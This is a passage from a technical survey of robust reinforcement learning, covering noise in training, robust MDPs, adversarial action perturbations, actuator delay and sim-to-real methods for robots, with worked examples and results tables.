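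J(π\*) ≥ J(π_noisy) and J(π\*) ≥ J(π_clean)

but these inequalities don't determine which of the two learned policies is better. The policy π_clean may fall short because it fits the wrong transition probabilities, and either policy may fall short because the agent hasn't learned well enough. At the junction, the wrong probabilities do no harm, since Right is best with or without faults. On the lake they are disastrous.

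The noise in Bono and colleagues' games is probably more like the junction case. The jumps don't depend on the agent's command and are about equally likely to lead to any state, so in Bellman's equation they add roughly the same amount to the value of every action in a given state. They affect the agent's best choice mainly by making its later consequences less certain, much as a lower discount factor would. The study used a discount factor of 0.9, and the jumps have a similar effect to lowering it to about 0.87 at low noise or 0.75 at high noise. A policy learned without noise may therefore be close to the best one for the noisy game.

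More training would not necessarily remove the advantage of training without noise. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best values only if the step size shrinks over time. With a fixed step size η and independent targets, an estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of √(η/(2 − η)) times that of the targets, or 16% for the study's step size of 0.05. Noisier targets therefore make the estimates less accurate, however long the agent trains.

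### Other learners and tasks

The games were tiny, and most of the agents stored their values in a table. Bono and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man tests with DQN, training 50 agents for 10,000 episodes each, and reported consistent results.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) reports a similar pattern for controllers with continuous actions. Even in noisier tests, controllers almost always did better after training with little noise, and best after training with none. Action noise in training made no difference except at certain high levels, where returns fell sharply. Any observation noise in training reduced returns to nearly zero. Training with external disturbances to the system's motion brought small improvements in the noisier tests, but these shrank as training continued, which is hard to reconcile with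 the idea that agents trained with noise just need more time.

*ENVS* (2026) compares two ways of training agents to use a desktop computer. ARPO is an online reinforcement learning method, while ENVS collects its training examples through a search that checks the results. These are the percentages of 300 tasks that each agent completed:

| Training | Test without noise | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|
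| ARPO, without noise | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, with noise | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| ENVS, without noise | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, with noise | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Training with noise made ARPO worse in both tests, although by only six tasks in the noisy one. It had little effect on ENVS, which suggests that the harm depends on how the agent learns from its attempts.

Many comparisons between noisy and normal games can't separate the difficulty of learning with noise from the difficulty of playing with it, because each agent trains and plays under the same conditions. Barsainyan and colleagues found much lower scores when 30% of actions were random, but they did not test how agents trained in normal games performed with random actions. Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions seemed to improve Rainbow's performance on Space Invaders, but that comparison has the same limitation.

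### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, mostly involving simulated robots. The benchmark can disturb the agent's observations of the state and reward, the action the agent carries out, or the environment itself, for example by changing gravity, wind or the length of a robot's torso. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

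Gu and colleagues use two main settings, one with the disturbance present during both training and testing, and one with it present only during testing. They ran PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its actions. In separate tests, they added the same noise to its observations. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the agent had not trained with it, which is the opposite of the Indoor-Training Effect.

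Disturbing actions also lowered returns in other tests. On a four-legged robot, disturbing PPO's actions every 50 steps lowered its return, and stronger disturbances lowered it further. When two agents controlled HalfCheetah together, disturbing the actions of both reduced the returns of both multi-agent methods tested. Disturbing only some of the agents reduced returns less.

The results for two methods designed to respect safety limits, CRPO and PCRPO, are harder to interpret. According to the main text, CRPO quickly got worse when its actions were noisy during training, while PCRPO did better than it had without noise. The appendix appears to describe the same test, but says that the disturbance affected the robot's observations and that both methods earned less reward.

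The benchmark's experiments don't show whether algorithms designed for robustness handle disturbed actions better than standard ones, because Gu and colleagues tested the robust algorithms only in changed environments. One of them, OMPO, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied or the robot's body changed shape. Another, RSC, kept its rewards steadier than ATLA and DBC did on two robot-arm tasks. The single-agent tests used only three training runs per method, so small differences may be due to luck.

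### Raising the noise gradually

An agent could learn the basics with little noise and then practise with more, much as Go-Explore added noise only in its second phase.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes training language model agents with noise that increases in steps from zero. The noise consists of ambiguous user instructions and imperfect feedback from software tools. The agents outperformed all the baselines on two standard noise-free benchmarks, and training with noise also made them more robust in noisy tests. Noise in training therefore doesn't always harm learning, but a comparison with those baselines can't show how much of the gain came from raising the noise gradually.

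*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares schedules more directly, although it trains agents for the worst case rather than for random noise. Its method adapts the required level of robustness during training. One baseline keeps that level fixed and high to show the instability or excessive caution that can result from training without a schedule. One of the tests replaces the agent's actions with random ones at a fixed rate.

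*LiRA* (2024) automatically adjusts the strength of the disturbance while a real robot learns. The disturbance stayed weak for the first half of training and became stronger later, though not steadily. Partway through training, the robot responded to simulated pushes by stiffening and standing in place. Later it became less stiff and walked in the direction of the push, which was safer when the push was strong. The stronger disturbance, the extra training time, or both may have caused the change. Starting with a weak disturbance can also help protect real hardware. During debugging, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

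## Training for the worst disturbance

Random disturbances during training rarely include the most harmful ones. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, tested a simulated four-legged robot called Ant that averaged a return of 5,548 when nothing disturbed its motor commands. Random changes to the commands lowered its return by 2%, to 5,447. When an adversary chose changes within the same size limit to do as much harm as possible, the return fell to 719.

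Training for the worst case means looking for the policy that does best against such an adversary. The theory behind it began with the different problem of planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

### Planning with uncertain probabilities

Estimates of transition probabilities always contain some error, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to it. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with an uncertainty set 𝒰, which contains every P that might be true. The objective is

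max_π min_{P∈𝒰} J_P(π)

where J_P(π) is the expected return of policy π under P. Each policy gets the lowest expected return that any P in the set would give it, and the best policy is the one whose lowest expected return is highest. The agent still averages over chance events. It is pessimistic only about their probabilities.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to build the uncertainty set so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. In the cliff example, the detour is better than the route beside the cliff if the agent slips on more than 1.3% of steps. After 10 slips in 1,000 steps, the estimate is 1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%. An ordinary agent uses the estimate and walks along the cliff, while a robust agent plans for 1.6% and takes the detour. After 100 slips in 10,000 steps, the interval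 narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%, so the robust agent walks along the cliff too.

Bellman's equation for a robust MDP has an extra minimum:

V(s) = max_a min_{P∈𝒰(s,a)} Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where 𝒰(s,a) is the set of possible probabilities for one state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, give an algorithm whose worst-case computing cost grows no faster than that of the ordinary equation.

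### Why the set has to be rectangular

Dynamic programming solves a long problem one state at a time, using Bellman's equation. The robust version picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, so the uncertainty set must allow every combination of these choices. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) calls this property rectangularity and proves that the main results of dynamic programming still hold for sets that have it. For example, if two slip probabilities can each lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the possible pairs fill a square. If the two must be equal, the possible pairs form only the square's diagonal, so the set isn't rectangular.

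Suppose the ice is equally slippery everywhere, with an unknown slip probability p between 0.2 and 0.4. To reach a reward of 1, the agent must cross one square without slipping and then slip on the next. Its chance of success is (1 − p)p, which is lowest at p = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. The robust Bellman equation instead picks the worst p for each square separately, using 0.4 on the first and 0.2 on the second, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. An agent that relies on this value would accept a guaranteed reward of 0.14 instead, even though the attempt is worth at least 0.16 for every possible p.

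A set can also be independent between states but link the actions within each state. Suppose one of two bridges is down and the agent doesn't know which. If it always takes the same bridge, its worst-case chance of crossing is zero, but choosing by coin toss guarantees a chance of one half. If every action were independent, the set would include the case where both bridges are down, and the coin toss wouldn't help. So the best robust policy can be random when the set links the actions in a state, but a fixed action in each state is enough when every action is independent.

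*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, dynamic programming works only for these two kinds of set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, adds that only these sets always have a policy that stays the same over time and is best from every starting state. Other sets can more accurately describe shared causes, such as ice that is equally slippery everywhere. But Xu and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for sets in general, so a designer often has to accept some impossible worst cases to get a solvable problem.

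### A sudden push or a steady force

Writing down a set of transition probabilities for a whole robot is difficult. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, instead let an adversary interfere with the action channel and limit its power with a single number α between 0 and 1. They define two criteria, where a is the agent's action, ā is the adversary's and ã is the realised action:

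- **Probabilistic:** ã = a with probability 1 − α, and ã = ā with probability α.
- **Noisy:** ã = (1 − α)a + αā at every step.

Under the probabilistic criterion, the adversary occasionally takes full control, which resembles a sudden push. The noisy criterion resembles a steady force, as when a robot is heavier than its designers assumed. This second criterion requires actions that can be blended, such as motor forces, whereas the probabilistic criterion also works for a choice between left and right.

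In cliff walking, an agent that moves at random 10% of the time has a 76% chance of passing all 11 exposed squares on the edge route. If an adversary chooses those moves instead, it always sends the agent off the cliff, and the chance falls to 0.9¹¹, or 31%.

The probabilistic criterion is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set determined by α, so the designer has only one number to choose. However, the agent prepares only for disturbances that an altered action could cause. It may be unprepared for a side wind, for example, if the wind moves the robot in ways that none of its motors could.

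Tessler and colleagues show the difference between the criteria with a single-state example in which the reward is ã² and actions range from −1 to 1. The agent maximises the reward by moving ã away from zero, while the adversary minimises it by moving ã towards zero. Let α be 0.1.

Under the probabilistic criterion, the agent chooses 1 and the adversary chooses 0, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Choosing at random between 1 and −1 would give the agent the same reward.

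Under the noisy criterion, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1. The realised action is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. Suppose the agent instead tosses a coin between 1 and −1, and the adversary has to choose without seeing the result. If the adversary still chooses −1, the realised action is 0.8 or −1, for an average reward of 0.82. Its best choice is now 0, which makes the realised action 0.9 or −0.9 and the reward 0.81. Tossing the coin therefore raises the guaranteed reward from 0.64 to 0.81. These are the guaranteed average rewards for three values of α:

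| α | Probabilistic | Noisy, fixed action | Noisy, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Under the probabilistic criterion, only one of the two acts at each step, so the value of a state splits into two separate parts:

V(s) = (1 − α) · max_a Q(s,a) + α · min_b Q(s,b)

The agent doesn't need to guess what the adversary will do in the current state, so a fixed action is always good enough. The Q-values include the effect of later takeovers, so the agent still learns to keep away from the cliff. Under the noisy criterion, the two actions blend before the environment responds, so the most harmful ā depends on a. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the adversary can choose the ā that best counters it.

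### Improving the agent and the adversary in turn

Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic problem with policy iteration, which alternates between the two policies:

1. Start with any policy for the adversary.
2. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best policy. The takeovers are now part of the transition probabilities, like the faulty steering at the junction, so any method for ordinary MDPs works.
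3. Calculate the value of every state when the agent and the adversary follow these policies.
4. In every state, change the adversary's action to the one with the lowest immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state.
5. Repeat from step 2 until neither policy changes.

With a discount of γ, each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, reducing the error tenfold takes at most 22 rounds.

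In a softer version, the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to its new policy in step 4. The factor is then 1 − η + γη, so with η = 0.1 the same reduction can take up to 230 rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the softer version to be less sensitive to errors. It also resembles how neural networks learn, through many small changes.

Step 4 is harder under the noisy criterion. The adversary can't pick the worst action in each state independently of the agent, because the harm an action does depends on the agent's choice. Each state becomes a small game in which both sides may need to randomise. Tessler and colleagues use the softer method for this criterion too, but as a heuristic with no proof that it converges.

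### Tests on simulated robots

For robots, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, a method that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values. They added a third network for the adversary. The agent and the adversary both use deterministic policies, which the theory supports for the probabilistic criterion but not for the noisy one.

They first tuned the method on Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three ways of exploring. They ran training five times for each setting and tested the final policies over 100 episodes without an adversary, using robot masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could change the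 results radically.

They then used α = 0.1 for both versions on other MuJoCo tasks, without retuning it. The tests changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones. In most tasks, both versions did better than DDPG, including when there was no disturbance.

This benefit had different causes in the two versions. In one experiment, the agent learned from the adversarial objective but collected its training data without interference. The noisy version kept most of its improvement, so the objective seems to have helped. The probabilistic version also needed the adversary's actions in the data. Even without added exploration noise, it beat DDPG, which suggests that the takeovers helped it explore.

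Robust training did not always help. On InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent also made the probabilistic version worse, although in theory the order of optimisation shouldn't matter.

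### Learning the probabilities at the same time

Policy iteration requires known transition probabilities and rewards. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents ARRLC, which learns both while solving the probabilistic problem. ARRLC trains in an undisturbed simulator and adds the takeovers itself.

ARRLC keeps a high and a low estimate of every Q-value. At each step, it usually takes the action with the highest high estimate, but with probability α it takes the one with the lowest low estimate, as an adversary might. After each episode, it updates both estimates with the equation for V(s) above, adding a margin to the high estimate and subtracting one from the low estimate. Both margins shrink as it collects more data. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates for the starting state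 limits how far the current policy can be from the best one.

With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed to come within a small margin m of the best return grows in proportion to

S · A · H³ / m²

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in the hardest cases, even for ordinary MDPs, so preparing for takeovers doesn't change how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the problem. Algorithms for general two-player games also solve this problem, but their guarantees are worse by a factor of A or H². For cliff walking with 100 steps, these factors are 4 and 10,000.

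The experiments used cliff walking and a pendulum, with α = 0.2 in training. The tests sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one or a fixed harmful one, such as a step towards the cliff. ARRLC generally earned much more reward than a similar algorithm that didn't account for replaced actions. ARRLC stores a separate estimate for every state and action at every step, so the guarantee doesn't extend to robots that rely on neural networks.

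### Replacing the adversary with a second critic

Training an adversary alongside the agent takes extra data and can be unstable. Nie and colleagues instead train a second critic, a network that estimates Q-values under attack. Its target is

r + γ · min_{|δ|≤ε} Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

where a′ is the agent's next action and δ is a change of at most ε to each part of it. The program searches for the worst δ by changing the action in small steps that lower the estimated value. Because the target already includes this minimum, the critic learns to account for attacks at every later step too.

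The agent's policy maximises a weighted average of two values, the ordinary Q-value and the Q-value under the worst attack. When an update that would improve one value would make the other worse, the program removes the conflicting part of each update before combining the two updates.

Nie and colleagues added this method to TD3, a successor to DDPG, and called the result OA-TD3. They compared it with plain TD3, TD3 trained with random action noise, and the two methods from 2019, for which they report the better score in each test. These are the average returns without disturbance and under the strongest attack:

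| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random noise | 2019 methods | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 5,330 → 2,130 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 3,830 → 1,064 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,887 → 778 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 11,167 → 2,902 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

OA-TD3 had the highest average in every column of the comparison, but the strongest attack still cut its return by 54% to 75%. Under that attack, its lead over the next-best method was smaller than OA-TD3's standard error on every task except Ant. Its advantage was clearer under a weaker attack, where it scored 4,928 on Ant, compared with 3,435 for TD3.

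The method also worked with PPO. On Walker2d, the PPO version averaged 1,936 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,415 for the best alternative.

These methods cover only part of what can go wrong between a command and a movement. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) multiplies the robot's commands by factors that stay constant throughout an episode, as a worn motor might. Its method doesn't apply directly to delayed actions or to motors that reach their limits.

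### Deliberate attacks on the action channel

The adversary in training usually stands in for accidents and modelling errors, but someone could also interfere with an agent's actions on purpose. Xu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who manipulates an autonomous vehicle's actuators without changing its policy.

Finding the strongest attack on a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem. The policy becomes part of the environment, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. An attacker that plans ahead can do far more harm than one that looks for the worst change at each step using ordinary Q-values, which assume that later actions won't be disturbed. On Ant, the step-by-step attack left TD3 with a return of 3,435, while the attack that accounted for later disturbances left it with 719. Testing a policy only with random noise or simple attacks can therefore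 make it look much safer than it is.

An attacker can also interfere during training so that the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing. Suppose the attacker wants an agent to learn to go left, and substitutes a worse action whenever the agent chooses anything else. If the agent records the actions it chose, going left will look best. If it records the actions carried out, it will attribute the bad results to the substituted actions, which gives it some protection as long as the record is accurate.

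Besides adversarial training, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describe safety filters, called shields, and recurrent networks, which can detect that the environment is responding differently. A shield can stop an altered command only if it checks the command after the attacker has changed it. They also cite a proof that rewarding a policy for being random gives some robustness, but consider such methods better suited to mild uncertainty than to specific attacks.

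### The cost of caution

The main objection to worst-case training is that it can lower performance too much in ordinary conditions, which are usually far more common. In Nie and colleagues' tests without disturbance, the 2019 methods achieved 91% of TD3's return on Hopper, 66% on Walker2d, 15% on HalfCheetah and 13% on Ant.

Only some of this loss came with protection against attacks. On Walker2d, the 2019 methods lost a third of the ordinary return but did better than TD3 under the strongest attack. On Ant and HalfCheetah, they did worse than TD3 both without attacks and under every attack, so the agent seems to have failed to learn the task properly.

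These results look very different from those of Tessler and colleagues, who found that robust training usually helped even without disturbance. They compared their methods with DDPG, an older and generally weaker baseline than TD3. OA-TD3 had the highest returns both with and without attack, which suggests that a large loss isn't inevitable.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) measured the trade-off by varying only the adversary's strength, α. They used the noisy criterion with SAC, another common method for robots. With α = 0.2, ordinary returns fell considerably on some tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, but most policies coped better when the robot's mass changed. With α = 0.01, ordinary returns were about the same as without an adversary, but the policies gained less robustness.

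Their method, A2P, adjusts α during training according to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. (The text describes weakening the adversary when the two actions are close, but the printed formula strengthens it.) On most of the four robot tasks, A2P came close to SAC's ordinary returns, while training with a fixed α gave lower ones. In tests with 121 combinations of mass and friction per task, A2P did better overall than both SAC and fixed-α training on all four tasks. It also did better than a version that varied α at random, so varying α does not by itself explain the whole improvement.

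Another way to reduce the cost is to remove impossible cases from the uncertainty set. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, study systems made of separate parts. Suppose one machine works with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and another independently works with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. A simple method calculates a range for each joint outcome:

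- Both work: 0.02 to 0.18
- Only the first works: 0.14 to 0.54
- Only the second works: 0.04 to 0.24
- Neither works: 0.28 to 0.72

If only the first machine matters, the worst case in these ranges gives it a 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16 probability of working, although the true probability is at least 0.2. This happens because the ranges include combinations that no pair of independent machines could produce. Schnitzer and colleagues use tighter limits that exclude many of these combinations. They also learn about each part separately, which can reduce the data needed by orders of magnitude. Both changes make the policy less cautious without weakening its guarantee.

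A designer can also choose an objective between the average and the worst case. In OA-TD3, more weight on ordinary Q-values improved returns under mild disturbances, while more weight on the second critic improved them under strong attacks. The exponential utility from the slippery cliff allows a similar choice through θ. The even gamble between 1 and 0 scored 0.28 with θ = 2. It scores 0.07 with θ = 10, and the score approaches the worst result, 0, as θ increases.

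Conditional value at risk, another common measure, is the average over the worst results, up to a chosen share of all results. For the same gamble, the worst 80% of results consist of 50 percentage points of zeros and 30 of ones, so the average is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. An adversary that could multiply the probability of any result by up to 1/0.8 would raise the chance of losing from 0.5 to 0.625, which gives the same average. Choosing a larger share is therefore equivalent to facing a weaker adversary, and with a share of 100% the agent maximises its ordinary expected return.

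## Robots: motors, delay and the reality gap

A real motor distorts a robot's commands in much the same ways every day, whereas an adversary in training can disturb them in whatever way does the most harm. A joint with stiff gears stops short of its target, and a slow control loop acts on old information. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the difference in behaviour between a simulator and the physical system it models. Much of the gap follows a pattern, so engineers can often measure it and train a policy to allow for it.

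### From command to movement

A robot's policy usually doesn't set motor forces directly. It picks a target angle for each joint, often tens of times a second, and a simpler controller turns each target into a torque, or turning force:

τ = K · (θ\* − θ) − D · ω

Here θ\* is the target angle, θ the current angle and ω the joint's speed. The constants K and D set the stiffness and damping, so the joint moves as if a spring pulled it towards the target. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, point out that simulators often assume the joint receives this torque in full and at once. Real joints depart from this in several ways:

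| Cause | What happens to the command | How it differs from independent random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Torque limit | The motor gives its maximum, however much more the controller asks for | It affects only large commands and always weakens them |
| Friction | The joint stops before it reaches the target | It always opposes the movement |
| Backlash, or play between gear teeth | After a change of direction, the motor turns briefly without moving the joint | It depends on which way the joint last moved |
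| Battery voltage | The motor's top speed falls as the battery drains | It changes over minutes and affects all the joints together |
| Wear | Friction and play change as parts age | It changes over weeks or months |
| Control-loop delay | The joint follows an old command | The error grows with the robot's speed and follows its direction of travel |

Suppose K is 30 newton-metres per radian, the value Yamamori and colleagues simulated for one of their motors, and friction can resist up to 0.6 newton-metres. The joint may stop when the controller's torque drops to 0.6 newton-metres, which leaves it 0.6/30 = 0.02 radians short of its target. At the end of a 70-centimetre arm, that is 1.4 centimetres. Independent noise of the same size at every step would average about 0.002 radians over 100 steps, but friction gives the same error each time the arm approaches the target from the same side.

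The regularity also makes friction easier to correct. A policy trained with realistic friction can aim 0.02 radians past the target, but it can't cancel noise it can't predict.

The action channel C(ã|s,a) can describe friction and torque limits as long as the state includes each joint's angle and speed. For backlash, the state must also include the direction of the last movement, and for delay it must include a list of past commands.

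### Acting on old information

Latency is the time from a sensor reading to when the resulting command takes effect. It includes the time to run the policy, send the command and get a response from the motor. Variation in latency is called jitter. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators leave out both because they advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action. A real robot keeps moving while the policy computes. At 1.5 metres a second, it travels 6 centimetres in 40 milliseconds.

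Suppose a robot in a corridor has to stop at square 3. It starts at square 0 and moves one square per command, but each command takes effect three steps late. Its policy is to move forward when it sees that it is short of square 3, move back when it is past it, and otherwise stay put. By the time it sees square 3, three more forward commands have yet to take effect, so it ends up at square 6. It then turns round, but the same delay makes it overshoot to square 0, and it keeps moving between squares 0 and 6 forever.

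A robot that remembers its last three commands can avoid this. If it sees square 0 and has three forward commands pending, it can work out that it will reach square 3, so it commands a stop. In general, with a delay of k steps, the state has to become

x = (s, a₁, a₂, …, a_k)

where s is the last state the agent saw and a₁ to a_k are the commands whose effects it hasn't yet seen. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes the list as a queue. Each step carries out the oldest command, whatever the agent now decides, and the new command joins the end.

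With this larger state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the result to Bertsekas in 1987 for delayed actions and to Altman and Nain in 1992 for delayed observations. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) notes that the two cases are equivalent if the delay is constant.

The number of states grows from |S| to |S| · |A|ᵏ. With 4 actions and a delay of 3 steps, there are 4³ = 64 times as many. The 11 cells of Frozen Lake where the agent acts would become 704 states, and a delay of 10 steps would multiply the original 11 by about a million.

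Many of these states are redundant. In the corridor, "forward, forward, stay" and "stay, forward, forward" bring the robot to the same square. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* proves that if nothing is random, merging states that lead to the same prediction leaves no more states than there would be without the delay and doesn't affect the best policy. On slippery ground, the robot can form only a belief about where its pending commands will take it. Few of these beliefs match exactly, and merging similar ones can reduce performance.

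### What delay does to trained policies

*Homeward* (2026) reports a simulated test of delay on robot policies that choose actions in batches, called chunks, from camera images and joint readings. When each chunk relied on observations 0.25 seconds old, the original policies' success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. Such a chunk repeats movements the robot has already made, because it was planned from a position the robot has since left.

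Jitter also matters on real robots. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (2018), a robot arm that carried out commands with varying delays lifted a block in 48% of attempts. The researchers then trained it further in simulation with 50% sticky actions, which delay a new command by one step on average, or 50 milliseconds at the controller's 20 steps a second. The success rate rose to 64%, though some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

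Delay has become more important as robot policies have grown. Some now use models with billions of parameters, which take 100 to 300 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions. The robot can pause during that time, or keep moving and plan from an old observation. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) studied how such a policy can keep learning while the robot moves. The researchers trained a small second network to steer the large one. They gave the small network the commands that the robot would carry out during the wait, and a newer observation taken partway through the computation.

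The tests used a pair of UR5e robot arms that had to plug in a connector, put a shoe in a bag and position a bag. The delay was 10 steps at 60 steps a second, or about 170 milliseconds. Success rose from about 40% to nearly 100% on all three tasks after 100 to 125 attempts. Standard versions of the same learning method, one with pauses and one without, struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks in that time.

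A network can take ten pending commands as extra inputs, so it doesn't need a separate table entry for every combination of commands. Using only the pending commands worked about as well as the full method on two tasks. On bag placement, the robot also needed the newer observation to reach a high success rate. The network can use pending commands to predict what the robot itself will do, but not to detect a disturbance that happens during the wait.

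### Measuring the motors

One way to narrow the gap is to make simulated motors behave like real ones. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Each of ANYmal's 12 joints has a spring between the motor and the leg, which makes the joint's response hard to describe with equations.

They first moved the robot's feet up and down at many speeds, pushed it by hand, and recorded the torque at every joint. This gave over a million measurements in less than four minutes. They then trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from the joint's speed and distance from its target, using the current values and those from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The earlier values let the network account for delays and for parts of the motor's state that the sensors can't measure.

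The network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres on data it hadn't trained on, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor that responds instantly. On data from the walking policies trained later, the errors were 0.97 and 5.74. The network was still far better than the ideal model, but its accuracy fell when the robot moved differently than it had during the measurements.

Hwangbo and colleagues trained walking policies in a simulator that included the network. They also trained policies with the ideal motor model and with a conventional model that they had tuned by hand for more than a week. When they ran the policies from these other two models on the real robot, its legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. The researchers think the likely cause was delay that the two models didn't represent properly.

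With the learned motor model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres a second, compared with 1.58 for the same policy in simulation. This was 25% faster than the robot's previous record. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested. Training also varied the simulated robot's masses and dimensions slightly for every motor model, so the falls came from the motor models.

The policies kept working through more than three months of heavy use, even though the robot gained about 2 kilograms and received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. A good motor model therefore doesn't have to match every later change exactly.

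The method needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. It also treats each motor separately, so it would miss interactions between them, such as those between hydraulic joints sharing a pressure supply.

### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator rather than making one version accurate. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a Fetch robot arm that pushed a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each simulated episode, the program drew new values for the physical properties of the arm and puck. The mass of each part of the arm could range from a quarter to four times its default value, and the puck's friction could vary fiftyfold. Altogether, 95 parameters varied. Training maximised the policy's average return over these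 versions, whereas a robust MDP optimises for the worst one.

The policy had a recurrent network, so it could use the results of its earlier pushes to adjust to the version it was in. Peng and colleagues compared it with memoryless policies and with versions that kept one property fixed during training. These are the success rates on the real arm:

| Policy | Success | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, everything randomised | 89% | 28 |
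| Memoryless, everything randomised | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, nothing randomised | 0% | 10 |
| Recurrent, masses of the arm's parts fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Recurrent, puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Recurrent, time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| Recurrent, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The improvement from 0% to 89% came from both randomisation and memory. Among the memoryless policies, randomisation alone raised success from 0% to 67%.

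The time between actions, a simple model of latency, was 40 milliseconds plus a random extra that averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. Training without that small variation reduced success by 60 percentage points. Training without sensor noise reduced it by a similar amount, and there were too few trials to tell which mattered more.

A designer still has to choose the ranges. Suppose an arm has to shove a puck to a target 20 centimetres away, and stopping within 7 centimetres of the target counts as a success. For a given shove, the distance the puck slides is inversely proportional to friction.

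- If friction in training ranges from 0.2 to 0.25, one shove can land within about 2 centimetres of the target for every value. If the real friction is 0.4, the puck stops 9 centimetres short.
- A range of 0.2 to 0.4 includes the real table, and one shove still lands within 7 centimetres throughout.
- With a range of 0.1 to 0.4, no single shove works at both ends. The best compromise misses by 12 centimetres at each.

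In the last case, a memoryless policy has to guide the puck slowly, even though a quick shove would have worked on the real table. A policy with memory can infer from a first push how slippery the table is, which is one reason it can cope with wider ranges.

Randomisation can also leave out an effect. If a simulator has no backlash, varying mass and friction won't necessarily teach the policy to handle it. However, training on varied conditions can help with unplanned changes. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, the recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials.

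### Learning a correction to the action

A third approach uses recordings of the real robot to correct the simulator. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, tried it on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall, which had to copy athletic movements from videos of people. The method has four steps:

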